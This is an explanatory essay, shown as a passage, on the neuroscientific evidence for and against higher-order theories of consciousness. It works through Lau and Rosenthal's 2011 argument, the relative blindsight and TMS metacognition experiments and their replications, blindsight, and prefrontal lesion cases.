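# Lau and Rosenthal's Empirical Case for Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness

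## The theory and the prediction that was tested

Higher-order theories of consciousness try to explain what separates a conscious mental state from an unconscious one. People can perceive things without experiencing them. For example, a word that flashes by too quickly to be seen can still influence what someone does next. According to higher-order theories, a perception becomes conscious only when the perceiver is also, in some way, aware of having it. Philosophers developed the idea and debated it mostly through philosophical argument. In 2011, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, then at Columbia University, and the philosopher David Rosenthal of the City University of New York published *Empirical Support for Higher-order Theories of Conscious Awareness* in Trends in Cognitive Sciences. Rosenthal had defended a version of the theory since the 1980s. Lau and Rosenthal argued that the theory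 makes testable predictions about the brain and that the evidence favoured it over its main rivals. They called their arguments inconclusive because the most decisive experiments were only beginning to appear.

### Being aware of one's own states

Higher-order theories start from the transitivity principle, the principle that no mental state is conscious if the person in it is wholly unaware of being in it. In *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) give the example of someone who is in pain but wholly unaware of it, and few people would call that pain conscious.

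Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008), in their earlier *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, argue that a person can be aware of something through a state that is not itself conscious. This is their reply to the objection that the principle is circular because it explains consciousness by more consciousness. For example, a subliminal stimulus changes behaviour, so the brain must register it, but the person does not experience it. The awareness that makes a pain conscious can be unconscious in the same way.

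Weisberg and Rosenthal hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person's awareness of it seems direct to that person and presents the state as that person's own. They require this because, if a friend points out that I am jealous, I may come to believe it without the jealousy becoming a conscious feeling.

When a person looks at a face, activity in her visual system represents the face. This is a first-order state, meaning a mental state that represents the world. On a first-order theory, this state alone determines whether she consciously sees the face and what the experience is like. On a higher-order theory, the same state could occur without any experience, and she consciously sees the face only if a further state, called a higher-order representation, represents her as seeing it. The higher-order representation usually stays unconscious, because she would need yet another representation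 directed at it to become conscious of it.

First-order theorists accept that unconscious perception happens. Most of them explain it by saying that the unconscious signal is weaker or travels through a different pathway, such as one below the cortex. This explanation suggests that unconscious perception should also work less well than conscious perception.

Some critics reject the theory's starting point, the transitivity principle. They grant that it picks out one sort of consciousness but argue that it misses the sort that matters, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel described as there being something it is like for a creature to be in a state. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that a state could hardly be like anything *for* someone who was unaware of it. This answer is plausible, but it depends on a contested reading of Nagel's phrase, and brain scans can't settle whether that reading is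 right.

Lau and Rosenthal list six variants of the approach, which differ over what the higher-order element is:

- In higher-order thought theory, Rosenthal's own view, it is a thought-like state.
- In higher-order perception theory, it works like an inner sense.
- In same-order theory, a single state represents both the world and itself.
- In the dispositional theory, the first-order state need only be disposed to give rise to a higher-order thought.
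- In the statistical inference view, which Lau had proposed, a decision process judges whether a first-order signal is reliable.
- In the radical plasticity thesis, the brain learns to redescribe its own first-order states.

According to Lau and Rosenthal, all six imply that a change in the higher-order representation is enough to change awareness, even if every first-order state stays the same. First-order theorists deny this, and the empirical case depends on that disagreement.

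### An added assumption about the brain

To test the claim, Lau and Rosenthal add an assumption about which brain areas are involved. They assume that first-order perceptual states depend on early sensory areas, while higher-order representations depend mainly on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and to some extent on the parietal cortex. Within the prefrontal cortex, they focus mainly on the dorsolateral region, the upper outer part of the frontal lobe.

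Lau and Rosenthal say openly that the theory does not entail that higher-order representations are in the prefrontal cortex (PFC). Brown, Lau and LeDoux likewise write in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* that the theory "is not about PFC per se". Other higher-order theorists put the representations elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Rocco Gennaro thinks that many conscious states need at most certain parietal, temporoparietal and cingulate areas.

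The prediction depends on the assumption that prefrontal activity carries higher-order representations. If experience survived the loss of the prefrontal cortex, a defender could reject that assumption and keep the theory. Likewise, prefrontal activity that tracks awareness supports the theory only for someone who already accepts the assumption.

The prediction is also looser than it seems. Lau and Rosenthal expect only a small part of prefrontal activity to matter. On the statistical inference view, a weakly active higher-order process can still register a signal that is not there, so less activity need not mean less awareness.

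### What the rival theories predict

With the anatomy in place, Lau and Rosenthal compare four theories on three questions.

| Theory | Is a change in the relevant prefrontal and parietal activity enough to change awareness? | Does awareness go with a capacity for better performance on perceptual tasks? | Does awareness go with higher cognitive functions, such as cognitive control? |
|---|---|---|---|
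| Higher-order | Yes | No | No |
| Global workspace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information integration | Yes | No | Maybe |
| First-order | No | Yes | No |

Global workspace theory holds that neurons with long-range connections in the prefrontal and parietal cortex form a network, the workspace. Information becomes conscious by entering this network, where it becomes available for many different tasks and for flexible control of behaviour. Both this theory and the higher-order view predict that the prefrontal cortex is involved, but they differ over what its activity does. According to Brown and colleagues, the workspace strengthens and spreads essentially the same signal, whereas a higher-order representation is a new representation *about* that signal. They therefore class the workspace theory as first-order, although Lau and Rosenthal treated it in 2011 as a rival separate from first-order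 theories.

Information integration theory ties awareness to a "core" system whose complex connections let it represent many possible states. Unconscious processing outside the core can still be strong and reliable, but it lacks this complexity. The "maybe" in the table comes from Giulio Tononi, the theory's originator, who suggested in a personal communication that tasks with very complex, context-dependent rules might need awareness.

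Lau and Rosenthal count philosophers such as Ned Block as first-order theorists, along with scientists who locate visual awareness in the visual areas themselves or in feedback from those areas to the primary visual cortex. They note that the "yes" on performance does not always follow from a first-order theory, though first-order theorists have generally assumed it. A first-order theorist could therefore drop that assumption and keep the theory.

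The higher-order and information integration rows have the same answers to the first two questions. An experiment that separates awareness from performance can therefore provide evidence against the workspace theory and the usual first-order view, but it does little to distinguish higher-order theory from information integration.

### Why performance has to be equal

Task performance is how well a subject detects or discriminates stimuli. The simplest measure is the percentage of correct answers. A better one comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions about noisy signals. It treats each stimulus as producing some amount of internal evidence, which varies from trial to trial. The measure d' (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the average evidence for two stimuli, divided by the spread:

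d' = (mean for stimulus 2 − mean for stimulus 1) / standard deviation

A high d' means the subject can tell the stimuli apart well, whatever bias she has towards one answer. The criterion is the amount of internal evidence she requires before she says "seen" or "confident". A cautious subject and a bold one can have the same d' but give very different reports because their criteria differ.

Sensory metacognition is the ability to tell which of one's perceptual judgments are correct. Someone has good sensory metacognition if her confidence is high when she is right and low when she is wrong. Researchers often use it to study higher-order processes, but Brown and colleagues stress that most higher-order theorists do not equate it with consciousness.

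Experiments on consciousness usually compare brain activity when people report seeing a stimulus with activity when they report not seeing it. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco point out in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds* that people usually also detect and identify a stimulus better when they see it. Any extra brain activity might therefore reflect better perception, or the thinking that better perception permits, instead of awareness.

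The remedy is to match performance by comparing two conditions in which subjects do equally well on the task but report different levels of awareness. Researchers have to find conditions that produce equal performance from the start, as Lau had done in an earlier experiment with masked shapes. Discarding the wrong answers afterwards is not enough, because some correct answers in the "unseen" condition will be lucky guesses, so the underlying perception would still differ between conditions.

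Equal d' suggests that the first-order signals are about equally good, so if awareness still differs, something other than signal quality must explain the difference. If the difference shows up in prefrontal activity, that counts against first-order theories, which predicted that such activity would not matter. It also counts against the workspace theory, which links prefrontal activity to a capacity for superior performance, because performance has not improved. Higher-order theory predicted that awareness and prefrontal activity would differ while performance stayed the same.

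The weak step is inferring equal first-order states from equal performance, as a worked example from Morales and colleagues shows. In condition A, two stimuli produce average evidence of −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 1. In condition B, the averages are −2 and +2, with a standard deviation of 2. In both conditions, d' is 2, and a subject who picks the stimulus by whether the evidence is below or above zero will be right about 84% of the time. If she reports high confidence whenever the evidence is below −2 or above +2, she will do so on about 16% of trials in condition A and about 52% in condition B.

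Her confidence has more than tripled, though her performance and criteria are unchanged, because the evidence takes more extreme values in condition B. Equal d' shows that two signals are equally useful for the task, not that they are identical, so a first-order theorist can say that awareness tracked the difference between them. Morales and colleagues raise a related worry about untested tasks, since performance can match across two conditions when telling stimulus 1 from stimulus 2 and still differ when detecting whether any stimulus was present.

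Morales and colleagues also set out another reply open to workspace theorists, that awareness may help people discriminate stimuli. If it does, matching performance removes part of the difference in awareness that researchers want to study, and leaves only a difference too small to affect the score. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* also questions whether performance capacity is a confound at all. Morales and colleagues concede some circularity, because what a researcher should hold constant depends partly on which theory she already finds credible.

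Relying on reports has its own problem, because subjects may say "seen" more often simply by lowering their criterion. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, a study in the journal eLife, used simulations and recordings of the brain's electrical activity to show that where subjects place their criterion can distort neural measures of conscious and unconscious processing. Mixing the conditions at random reduces the problem, since people find it hard to shift their criterion from one trial to the next, but does not remove it entirely.

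Most of the experiments so far compare two intermediate levels of reported awareness, so they bear more directly on differences in clarity between experiences than on why there is any experience at all.

### Two channels or two stages

Suppose that awareness does change while performance stays the same. Lau and Rosenthal consider two models of how this could happen.

In the two-channel model, a conscious and an unconscious process run in parallel. Both contribute to performance, but only the conscious one produces awareness and reports of it. Awareness can rise without any change in performance if the unconscious channel weakens just enough to compensate. A workspace theorist can adopt this model, so a difference in awareness at matched performance does not refute every version of the workspace theory.

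The hierarchical model puts the processes in series. An unconscious first stage drives performance, and a later stage monitors the first and determines what enters awareness. Awareness can therefore change while performance stays fixed, without two opposite changes having to cancel out.

Lau and Rosenthal also give a reason why a brain would need a monitoring stage. Neural activity is noisy, so a high level of activity may reflect high background noise rather than a real stimulus. A monitoring stage would detect whether the signal stands out from that noise.

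Lau and Rosenthal cite a 2010 comparison by Brian Maniscalco and Lau in which the hierarchical model fitted the data better. Morales and colleagues, who include Maniscalco, describe a 2016 comparison by the same pair with a similar result. These results support a two-stage design, though both tests came from Lau and a close collaborator. They do not establish Rosenthal's theory, because a stage that checks whether a signal is reliable need not represent the person as seeing a face. Lau and Rosenthal think that monitoring is probably how awareness of first-order states arises, but they list the relation between monitoring and this awareness among their open questions.

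### Whether awareness has a function

If performance on perceptual and cognitive tasks depends mostly on first-order states, and awareness can change while those states stay the same, then awareness itself may add little to what people can do. Lau and Rosenthal consider this possible but take no position on whether it is true.

Lau and Rosenthal point to experiments in which unconscious information influenced task preparation, response inhibition, learning and even mental arithmetic. They also argue that researchers tend to underestimate unconscious processing. Experimenters usually make a stimulus invisible by degrading it until people can only guess at it. If those people then do badly on another task, the cause may be the poor signal rather than the lack of awareness.

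The test is fairer when performance is matched across conditions. Morales and colleagues describe a study by Ai Koizumi and colleagues in which people identified striped patterns equally well but with different levels of confidence. Higher confidence did not improve performance on two tests of cognitive control. However, the differences in confidence were small (about 2.0 versus 2.3 on a four-point scale in one comparison), so the study could have missed a real benefit.

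Higher-order theory would survive the discovery of a clear function for awareness, because it does not rule one out. Lau and Rosenthal count this as an advantage over rival theories that include a claim about function from the start. This neutrality also means that evidence about function can do little to confirm the theory. Lau and Rosenthal acknowledge that they have not explained why higher-order representations exist. Brown and colleagues later speculated that metacognition may have evolved first, for reasons unrelated to consciousness, and that the brain may then have reused the same machinery.

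## Equal performance with different awareness

Lau and Rosenthal's main example of matched performance comes from a 2006 experiment by Lau and the neuroscientist Richard Passingham, reported in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*. Lau and Passingham looked for two conditions in which healthy people identify a shape equally well but differ in how often they say they saw it. They called this difference relative blindsight, after blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they deny seeing.

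### A square, a diamond and a mask

On each trial, a square or a diamond flashed on a black screen, followed by a mask whose inner edges touched the shape's outline. This is called metacontrast masking. Accuracy is high when the mask follows almost at once, drops as the delay grows, and recovers as it grows further. Because the curve is U-shaped, a short delay and a long one can produce the same accuracy.

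After each trial, participants reported whether the target was a square or a diamond and whether they had seen it or just guessed. They were about equally accurate when the mask came 33 or 100 milliseconds after the target, but they said "guessed" more often at 33 milliseconds.

Lau and Passingham then used functional MRI to compare brain activity at the two delays. The middle part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active at the longer delay, when people reported seeing more. According to extracts from the paper in Bownds (2006), *Brain correlates of visual consciousness*, no other area differed, and parietal activity did not differ even at a lenient statistical threshold. Activity in parietal and several other regions did differ between correct and incorrect trials. Lau and Passingham suggested that some earlier studies had linked parietal activity to consciousness only because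 they did not match performance.

### Whether the two delays were comparable

The psychologists Jannati and Di Lollo (2012) argued in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking* that people relied on different visual cues at the two delays. The visual system merges images that arrive within about 40 milliseconds of each other, so at the short delay the target and mask look like one picture. The only clue to the shape is four small black triangles where the background shows through. At the long delay, people see the shape itself. They may be less willing to say "seen" when they inferred the shape from the triangles.

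Jannati and Di Lollo first repeated the original experiment with 30 students and found the same effect, at delays of 35 and 105 milliseconds. They then tested 22 other students with a target made of two columns of dots with one dot missing. Participants said whether the gap was on the left or right, so they needed the same cue at every delay. Two pairs of delays produced equal accuracy, and in both pairs the rate of "seen" reports was also about equal.

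This objection is serious because the argument works only if the first-order states are the same at both delays. A shape inferred from triangles and a shape seen directly are probably different first-order states. The second experiment is less decisive because it changed the stimulus as well as the cue, and a test of 22 people could give a null result even if there were a small effect. Jannati and Di Lollo accept that relative blindsight may be possible in principle.

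Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight* (2015), raised a different concern, bias in how people answer. In their replication, the effect disappeared when they measured performance with a two-alternative forced-choice task, which presents both alternatives on every trial and so reduces the influence of a preferred answer. It also disappeared when they changed how much confidence a "seen" response required. When they used bias-free measures of both performance and awareness, they found no relative blindsight.

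In their reply, *Who's afraid of response bias?*, Peters, Ro and Lau (2016) acknowledge that the 2006 study did not monitor stimulus timing carefully. However, they report that Maniscalco and Lau reproduced the effect with stimuli that better matched the visual cues, using d' to measure performance. They also consider it unlikely that people favoured "square" over "diamond" more at one delay than at the other.

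They compare the shifting threshold to the definition of "overweight". With a cutoff of 200 pounds, the United States probably has a larger share of overweight people than Hong Kong. With a cutoff of 50 pounds, nearly everyone in both places is overweight, and with a cutoff of 600 pounds, almost no one is, but the difference in weight remains. In Balsdon and Azzopardi's data, the effect disappeared at the most liberal threshold, where any confidence above the lowest rating counted as "seen".

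The comparison shows that an extreme threshold can hide a real difference, but not that the difference is in experience, since an extreme threshold would also hide a difference in willingness to say "seen".

Peters and colleagues add that Lau's laboratory no longer uses this paradigm because the effect, though replicable, is small and better methods probably exist. Complete blindsight in healthy people has been harder to find. In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau found no evidence that healthy observers could discriminate masked stimuli without any awareness of them.

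### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex

A brain scan cannot show whether prefrontal activity causes awareness or merely accompanies it. In 2010, Elisabeth Rounis, Lau and colleagues tested this with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which uses magnetic pulses to alter brain activity in a small area. They applied rapid bursts to the left and right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for 20 seconds each and compared the results with those of sham stimulation. Researchers think such bursts can suppress activity for up to 20 minutes, so people can do the task after the distracting pulses have stopped.

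Twenty participants saw a square and a diamond side by side, followed by a mask. They said which shape was on which side and rated the view as "clear" or "unclear". The software adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75%.

Rounis and colleagues introduced a measure of sensory metacognition called meta-d'. Researchers calculate it from how often someone says "clear" after correct answers and how often after wrong ones. Meta-d' is the d' that would produce those two rates in an ideal observer, whose ratings use all the evidence behind the answers. For example, suppose someone has a d' of 2 and says "clear" after 59% of her correct answers and 14% of her wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d' of 2 would have the same rates, so her meta-d' is also 2. If she says "clear" after 30% of her wrong answers instead, her meta-d' falls to about 1.2, though she identifies the shapes as well as before.

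Real stimulation reduced meta-d', a measure of metacognition, but sham stimulation did not. Lau and Rosenthal overstated the result in 2011 when they wrote that the stimulation also lowered reports of visual awareness. Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, point out that reports of visibility fell after both real and sham stimulation, which Rounis and colleagues thought might reflect a learning effect. The study therefore supports a prefrontal role in judging one's own perception rather than in awareness itself.

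Bor and colleagues tried to replicate the study with 90 volunteers in five groups, but had them rate their confidence instead of clarity. One group received stimulation to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, and a control group received it at the top of the head. In the final analysis of 53 people, with 12 in each of these two groups, they found no loss of metacognition.

Of the 37 excluded volunteers, 27 had at least one response rate below 5% or above 95%. Meta-d' becomes unreliable at such extremes because the calculation converts each rate into a z-score, which moves further from zero without limit as the rate nears 0% or 100%. A rise from 50% to 54% changes the z-score by 0.1, but a rise from 95% to 99% changes it by about 0.7, so a few unusual answers at the extremes can greatly change the result. The same rule would have excluded 13 of the 20 participants in the original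 study.

When Bor and colleagues kept the unstable data, one comparison showed an effect, which Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters took as a successful replication. Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) summarise Ruby and colleagues' argument in *Response to Ruby et al*. Simulations had shown that keeping all participants did not increase false positives, so the exclusions were unnecessary and only made a real effect harder to detect. A Bayesian analysis of the same data also appeared to favour the original finding.

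Bor and colleagues answer that data should be excluded if they do not measure metacognition, whatever the false-positive rate. They add that the positive result was fragile, since its one-tailed p-value was 0.03, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, and it disappeared with two other methods of estimating meta-d'. It seemed to come from better metacognition in the control group rather than worse metacognition after prefrontal stimulation. In a second experiment, they tested 27 people repeatedly and found no one who consistently showed the original pattern.

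Bor and colleagues have the better argument about the positive result, but a comparison of 12 people with 12 others could easily miss a modest effect. Later studies have not settled the matter. Lapate, Samaha and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported*, note that Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues (2016) found *better* metacognition after prefrontal stimulation, though at a site further forward. They add that neither Rounis nor Bor used brain scans to position the coil, so the pulses may have reached different areas in different people.

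Lapate and colleagues, who did use scans, found that stimulating the left lateral prefrontal cortex in 28 people reduced metacognition about whether a barely visible face was upright or upside down. Meta-d' fell (p = 0.046), but the drop was not significant once they subtracted d' to account for performance (p = 0.094). Stimulation did not affect metacognition about whether the face looked happy or fearful. Accuracy and overall visibility ratings also stayed the same, so this study too is evidence about metacognition rather than about how much people see.

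### Attention, reporting and prefrontal activity

Critics also argue that prefrontal activity reflects attending to a stimulus or reporting it, rather than being aware of it. Lau and Rosenthal discuss two studies in which people did an unrelated task while targets appeared. Visible targets produced more activity than masked ones in early visual areas but not in the prefrontal cortex.

Lau and Rosenthal reply that nobody asked the participants whether they had seen the targets, and people tend to overestimate how much they see outside their focus of attention. They also argue that attention cannot explain the TMS result, because a change in attention should have changed performance. The point about missing reports is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, since asking for a report brings back the activity that critics want to exclude. The TMS argument depends on a result that later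 researchers have struggled to reproduce.

Recordings from inside the skull provide more precise evidence. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of patients with electrodes in their brains, mostly implanted to locate the source of epileptic seizures. In two of these studies, patients could not prepare their answer until 650 milliseconds had passed, and the prefrontal cortex still responded more strongly to faint striped patterns when patients reported seeing them. In one of these two studies, the onset times of the responses formed an early and a late cluster, and the early cluster may reflect awareness itself. But the delay removes only movement preparation, because patients still had to decide whether they had seen something.

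Stockart and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained a program to tell from brain activity whether a patient had reported seeing a face. When patients then watched faces without having to report anything, the program could distinguish stronger from fainter faces using activity in the ventral visual cortex, but not in the frontal or parietal cortex. This fits a first-order theory better than a higher-order one. However, patients may have paid less attention without a task, and electrodes that average over many neurons can miss a signal carried by a few.

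A large adversarial collaboration, in which researchers test rival theories against predictions specified in advance, compared workspace theory with information integration theory. It included recordings from 34 patients looking at clearly visible images. Researchers could identify an image's category from activity at the back of the brain for as long as the image was on the screen, but from prefrontal activity only briefly after it appeared. Workspace theory predicts another burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappears, but Stockart and colleagues found only anecdotal evidence of one.

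The collaboration did not test higher-order theory, and it had no condition in which people failed to see the images. A higher-order theorist can also say that prefrontal activity only points to a representation in the visual cortex, so it need not encode the image's category. But the experience presumably lasts as long as the image is visible. If the prefrontal signal does end sooner, the theorist has to explain what keeps the experience conscious.

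### Inflated awareness and Block's overflow argument

Lau and Rosenthal also draw on attention experiments by Rahnev, Lau and colleagues. Attention normally helps people detect things, but when the researchers matched d' between attended and unattended stimuli, people reported seeing the unattended ones more often and with more confidence. Lau and Rosenthal call this inattentional inflation.

The whole visual scene seems vivid to us, even though the eye picks up little detail or colour at the edges and people often miss changes in places they are not attending to. Lau and Rosenthal suggest that this is because the higher-order system misclassifies noisy signals as reliable. They acknowledge that memories of earlier glances could also fill in the detail.

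The worked example from Morales and colleagues, in which both conditions have a d' of 2, also shows how inflation could arise. Suppose attended stimuli produce the evidence in condition A, with averages of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. Without attention the evidence is noisier, so the experimenter uses stronger stimuli to keep d' at 2, and the averages and standard deviation double, as in condition B. If subjects say "seen" only when the evidence is below −2.5 or above +2.5, they say it on about 7% of attended trials and 41% of unattended ones.

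To make the two rates equal, people would have to double their criterion to 5 for unattended stimuli. Inflation occurs when they fail to adjust for the extra noise. Meta-d' is 2 in both cases, so a bias-free measure would not detect the change. Balsdon and Azzopardi's null result with such measures therefore cannot rule out a difference of this kind.

Inflation matters for a dispute with Ned Block, who argues that experience "overflows" what people can report. Block relies on an experiment by the psychologist George Sperling, who briefly flashed three rows of four letters. People said they saw all the letters but could name only some. When Sperling played a tone after the letters vanished to indicate which row to report, they could name the four letters in that row. Since they did not know in advance which row it would be, Block concludes that they consciously saw all 12 letters in detail.

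Rosenthal replies that the first-order state contains all the detail, but people are conscious of most of it only as a block of letters. The tone then makes them aware of the details of one row. Lau and Rosenthal cite experiments in which people failed to notice odd symbols among the letters they were not asked about. They suggest that inflation explains why people still feel they saw every letter.

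Brown (2012), in *The myth of phenomenological overflow*, reports Block's answer that the inflation results show only that confidence is a poor guide to experience. Brown objects that this assumes experience depends on first-order activity, which is the point in dispute. He also says that both sides can account for the Sperling results, because both accept that the brain holds more detail than people can report. They disagree about whether the unreported detail is conscious.

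People do not always overstate what they see, so inflation is not a general rule about unattended things. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports experiments in which an unexpected object appeared while people were busy with another task. Those who said they had noticed nothing could still, as a group, answer questions about the object better than chance. People were also generally reluctant to say they had noticed something, so they may have been aware of more than they reported.

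### A change in experience or only in answering

A higher-order theorist can say that people who say "seen" on 41% of trials instead of 7% really do see more, because the monitoring process accepts more of the signals as real. A first-order theorist can agree that they see more, but because the evidence itself is more extreme. A sceptic can say that the experience is the same and only the answers differ.

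Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by asking people to reproduce what they saw. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) concluded that expectations and rewards can change people's decisions about a stimulus without changing how it looks to them. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* again found that changing how often a stimulus appeared, or what people gained by reporting it, did not change how people reproduced its appearance.

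*The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* reported different results. People reproduced a pattern at higher contrast when it appeared more often, and sometimes when the penalty for missing it was larger. The researchers attribute this to the act of deciding whether a stimulus was present, which may influence how people reproduce it afterwards.

These studies show that people can say "seen" more often without seeing more. They do not settle what happened in Lau and Passingham's experiment, which offered no reward for either answer, or in the inflation example, where the criterion stays fixed and the evidence changes. A more direct test would match d' with and without attention and then ask people to reproduce the contrast of each stimulus. If unattended stimuli looked stronger, this would be evidence that inflation changes experience, but it would not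 show whether the change came from the first-order state or a higher-order one.

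## Blindsight, frontal damage and hallucinations

Experiments with healthy people produce only small differences in awareness when performance is equal, but brain damage can produce much larger ones. In blindsight, the damage is usually to the primary visual cortex (V1), the area at the back of the brain through which most visual signals reach the rest of the cortex. Patients deny seeing anything in the affected part of their visual field but guess better than chance about what is there.

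### Blindsight and the distant effects of damage

Blindsight seems at first to support first-order theories. Patients with damage to visual cortex lose conscious visual experience even though their prefrontal cortex is intact. If the prefrontal cortex makes vision conscious, it is not obvious why damage to visual cortex should abolish that experience.

Lau and Rosenthal reply that damage to one area often changes activity in others. In one study they cite, Arash Sahraie and colleagues (1997) scanned a patient, GY, while showing him movement in either the blind or the intact half of his visual field. The philosopher Benjamin Kozuch (2013) reports in *Prefrontal lesion evidence against higher-order theories of consciousness* that GY's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when he said he was aware of the movement. Davidson, Persaud, Lau and colleagues later studied a single patient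 and found less prefrontal activity when the patient was unaware, even when performance was equal.

These results fit higher-order theory, but they do not show that the prefrontal difference caused the loss of awareness. Signals from the blind field mostly bypass V1, unlike those from the intact field, so the first-order states differ even if performance is the same. A first-order theorist can say that this first-order difference removed the experience and that prefrontal activity fell as a result.

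Morales and Lau (2018), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, suggest how damage to V1, an early visual area, could disrupt a later stage of processing. Some visual signals probably bypass V1 through a relay in the thalamus. These signals are good enough to guide a guess but too degraded to support a judgement that one has seen something. V1 would then be necessary but not sufficient for normal conscious vision.

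A computer model by Antoine Pasquali and colleagues (2010) works in a similar way. One artificial neural network performs a task, and a second learns to judge how well the first is doing. Damage early in the system can disrupt the second network's judgements while the first still performs above chance. The model shows that a two-stage system could behave like a blindsight patient, but not that patients' brains work this way.

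### Whether the patients really see nothing

The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight patients have degraded conscious vision and a high criterion for reporting it, rather than perception without awareness, as the condition is usually described. A patient with a faint, strange impression might say "no" when asked if she saw anything, and then use the same impression to guess correctly.

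In 1997, researchers tested whether caution alone could explain the results of one patient who was blind in half of his visual field. They used the same stimulus in a yes-no task, in which he said whether it had appeared, and in a forced-choice task. They measured his sensitivity separately from his criterion, so caution alone should not have made his sensitivity differ between the tasks. He was significantly more sensitive in the forced-choice task, but healthy people were not.

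This counts against a simple appeal to caution, but a less simple version survives. Suppose the patient's criterion drifts from trial to trial. If the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 and the criterion has a standard deviation of *s*, the yes-no task will yield a sensitivity of

measured d' = true d' / √(1 + *s*²)

With a true d' of 1 and an *s* of 1, the measured d' is about 0.71. A forced choice between two alternatives avoids this reduction because it does not need a fixed criterion. A defender of Phillips's view would have to explain why the patient's criterion was so much less stable than other people's, though someone judging faint and unfamiliar impressions might well be inconsistent.

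The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the patient had any experience at all, since degraded conscious vision could differ from normal vision in more than its criterion. If Phillips is right, Lau and Rosenthal can no longer use blindsight as a striking example of performance without awareness, nor can first-order theorists use it to show that V1 damage abolishes experience.

### Vision after frontal damage

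Higher-order theory seems to predict that prefrontal damage will disturb conscious vision, and critics have long objected that such damage does not. Kozuch collects the evidence, including a 1949 study in which Robert Heath and colleagues examined 23 psychiatric patients before and after surgeons removed parts of the prefrontal cortex on both sides. Three of them had lost tissue specifically from the dorsolateral region. The researchers tested sharpness of vision with letter charts and looked for blind spots by moving small white objects against a black screen. They found no loss of sharpness, visual field or colour vision, and no patient reported that the world looked different.

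Richard Brickner (1936) described a man who had lost nearly all of his prefrontal cortex on both sides. The man became childlike and boastful, but tests found no visual deficit. Brickner's book quotes him at length, and he never mentions a change in how things looked.

These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because reading a letter chart measures performance, which higher-order theory expects to survive when awareness changes. Lau and Rosenthal make the same point about studies of animals with brain damage. Testing for blind spots comes closer to measuring awareness, since the patient has to report when an object is visible. Otherwise, the argument depends on patients volunteering that their experience had changed. Kozuch thinks they would have said so, but acknowledges that people who go blind in half their visual field sometimes don't notice until someone tests them.

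Lau and Rosenthal call it a "myth" that prefrontal damage leaves visual perception unaffected. They argue that comparing prefrontal damage with V1 damage is unfair, because losing V1 cuts off most of the visual input to the rest of the cortex. Prefrontal damage is also usually on one side, and the other side can take over some of the lost functions. This could explain why many patients seem to see normally, but it doesn't apply to Heath and Brickner's patients, who had damage on both sides.

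Lau and Rosenthal's own example of damage to both sides is a patient studied by the neuroscientist Robert Knight and colleagues. He had large lesions in the lateral prefrontal cortex and barely responded to the outside world, as if he had lost all awareness. Kozuch compares him to people with akinetic mutism, who lie or sit awake and follow objects with their eyes but do not speak or act. One woman who recovered from it said she had been able to follow conversations but had "nothing to say". Knight's patient may likewise have remained conscious but lost the will or ability to respond.

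Lau and Rosenthal also cite monkeys that behaved as though blind after large lesions to the frontal and parietal cortex on one side, but these lesions extended well beyond the prefrontal cortex. An animal that behaves as though blind has also lost the ability to perform visual tasks, which higher-order theory predicts it would keep. Lau and Rosenthal themselves say that the cases of Knight's patient and the monkeys are equally compatible with workspace theory and information integration theory.

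The most specific evidence from patients comes from Antoine Del Cul and colleagues (2009). They briefly showed a target character, followed by a mask of four characters arranged in a cross, and varied the interval between target and mask. Patients with prefrontal damage needed an interval about 20 milliseconds longer than healthy people did to report seeing the target. According to Lau and Rosenthal, the damage affected these reports more than it affected performance. They also argue that attention did not explain the result, because performance was impaired by a similar amount however the researchers directed attention.

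Performance did fall, however, so some of the difference in awareness may reflect poorer perception. Morales and Lau later described performance in this study as constant, which is hard to reconcile with Lau and Rosenthal's account. Morales and Lau also cite a 2014 study by Stephen Fleming and colleagues, in which prefrontal damage halved patients' sensory metacognition but left performance intact. Like the magnetic stimulation experiments, this study is better evidence about how people judge their perceptions than about the perceptions themselves.

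### Kozuch's argument from missing content

Even if Del Cul's patients did lose some awareness, they may not have lost it in the way that higher-order theory predicts. Kozuch (2021), in *Underwhelming force*, argues as follows:

1. If a brain area produces higher-order representations, damage to it should reduce how many the brain can produce.
2. A first-order state without a higher-order representation is not conscious, so part of the person's experience should go missing. It should not merely change, as when red turns to green.
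3. Missing visual content should resemble blindness in part of the visual field, or an agnosia, such as losing the experience of colour or movement.
4. Ordinary vision includes colour, shape, distance and movement at many places at once, so it needs a great many higher-order representations. Even mild damage should therefore remove many conscious states.

Prefrontal neurons take part in many representations, and neighbouring neurons often do not represent neighbouring parts of the visual field. Kozuch therefore expects the gaps to be scattered and to shift from moment to moment. A patient might lose colour in one place, then the shape of an object somewhere else.

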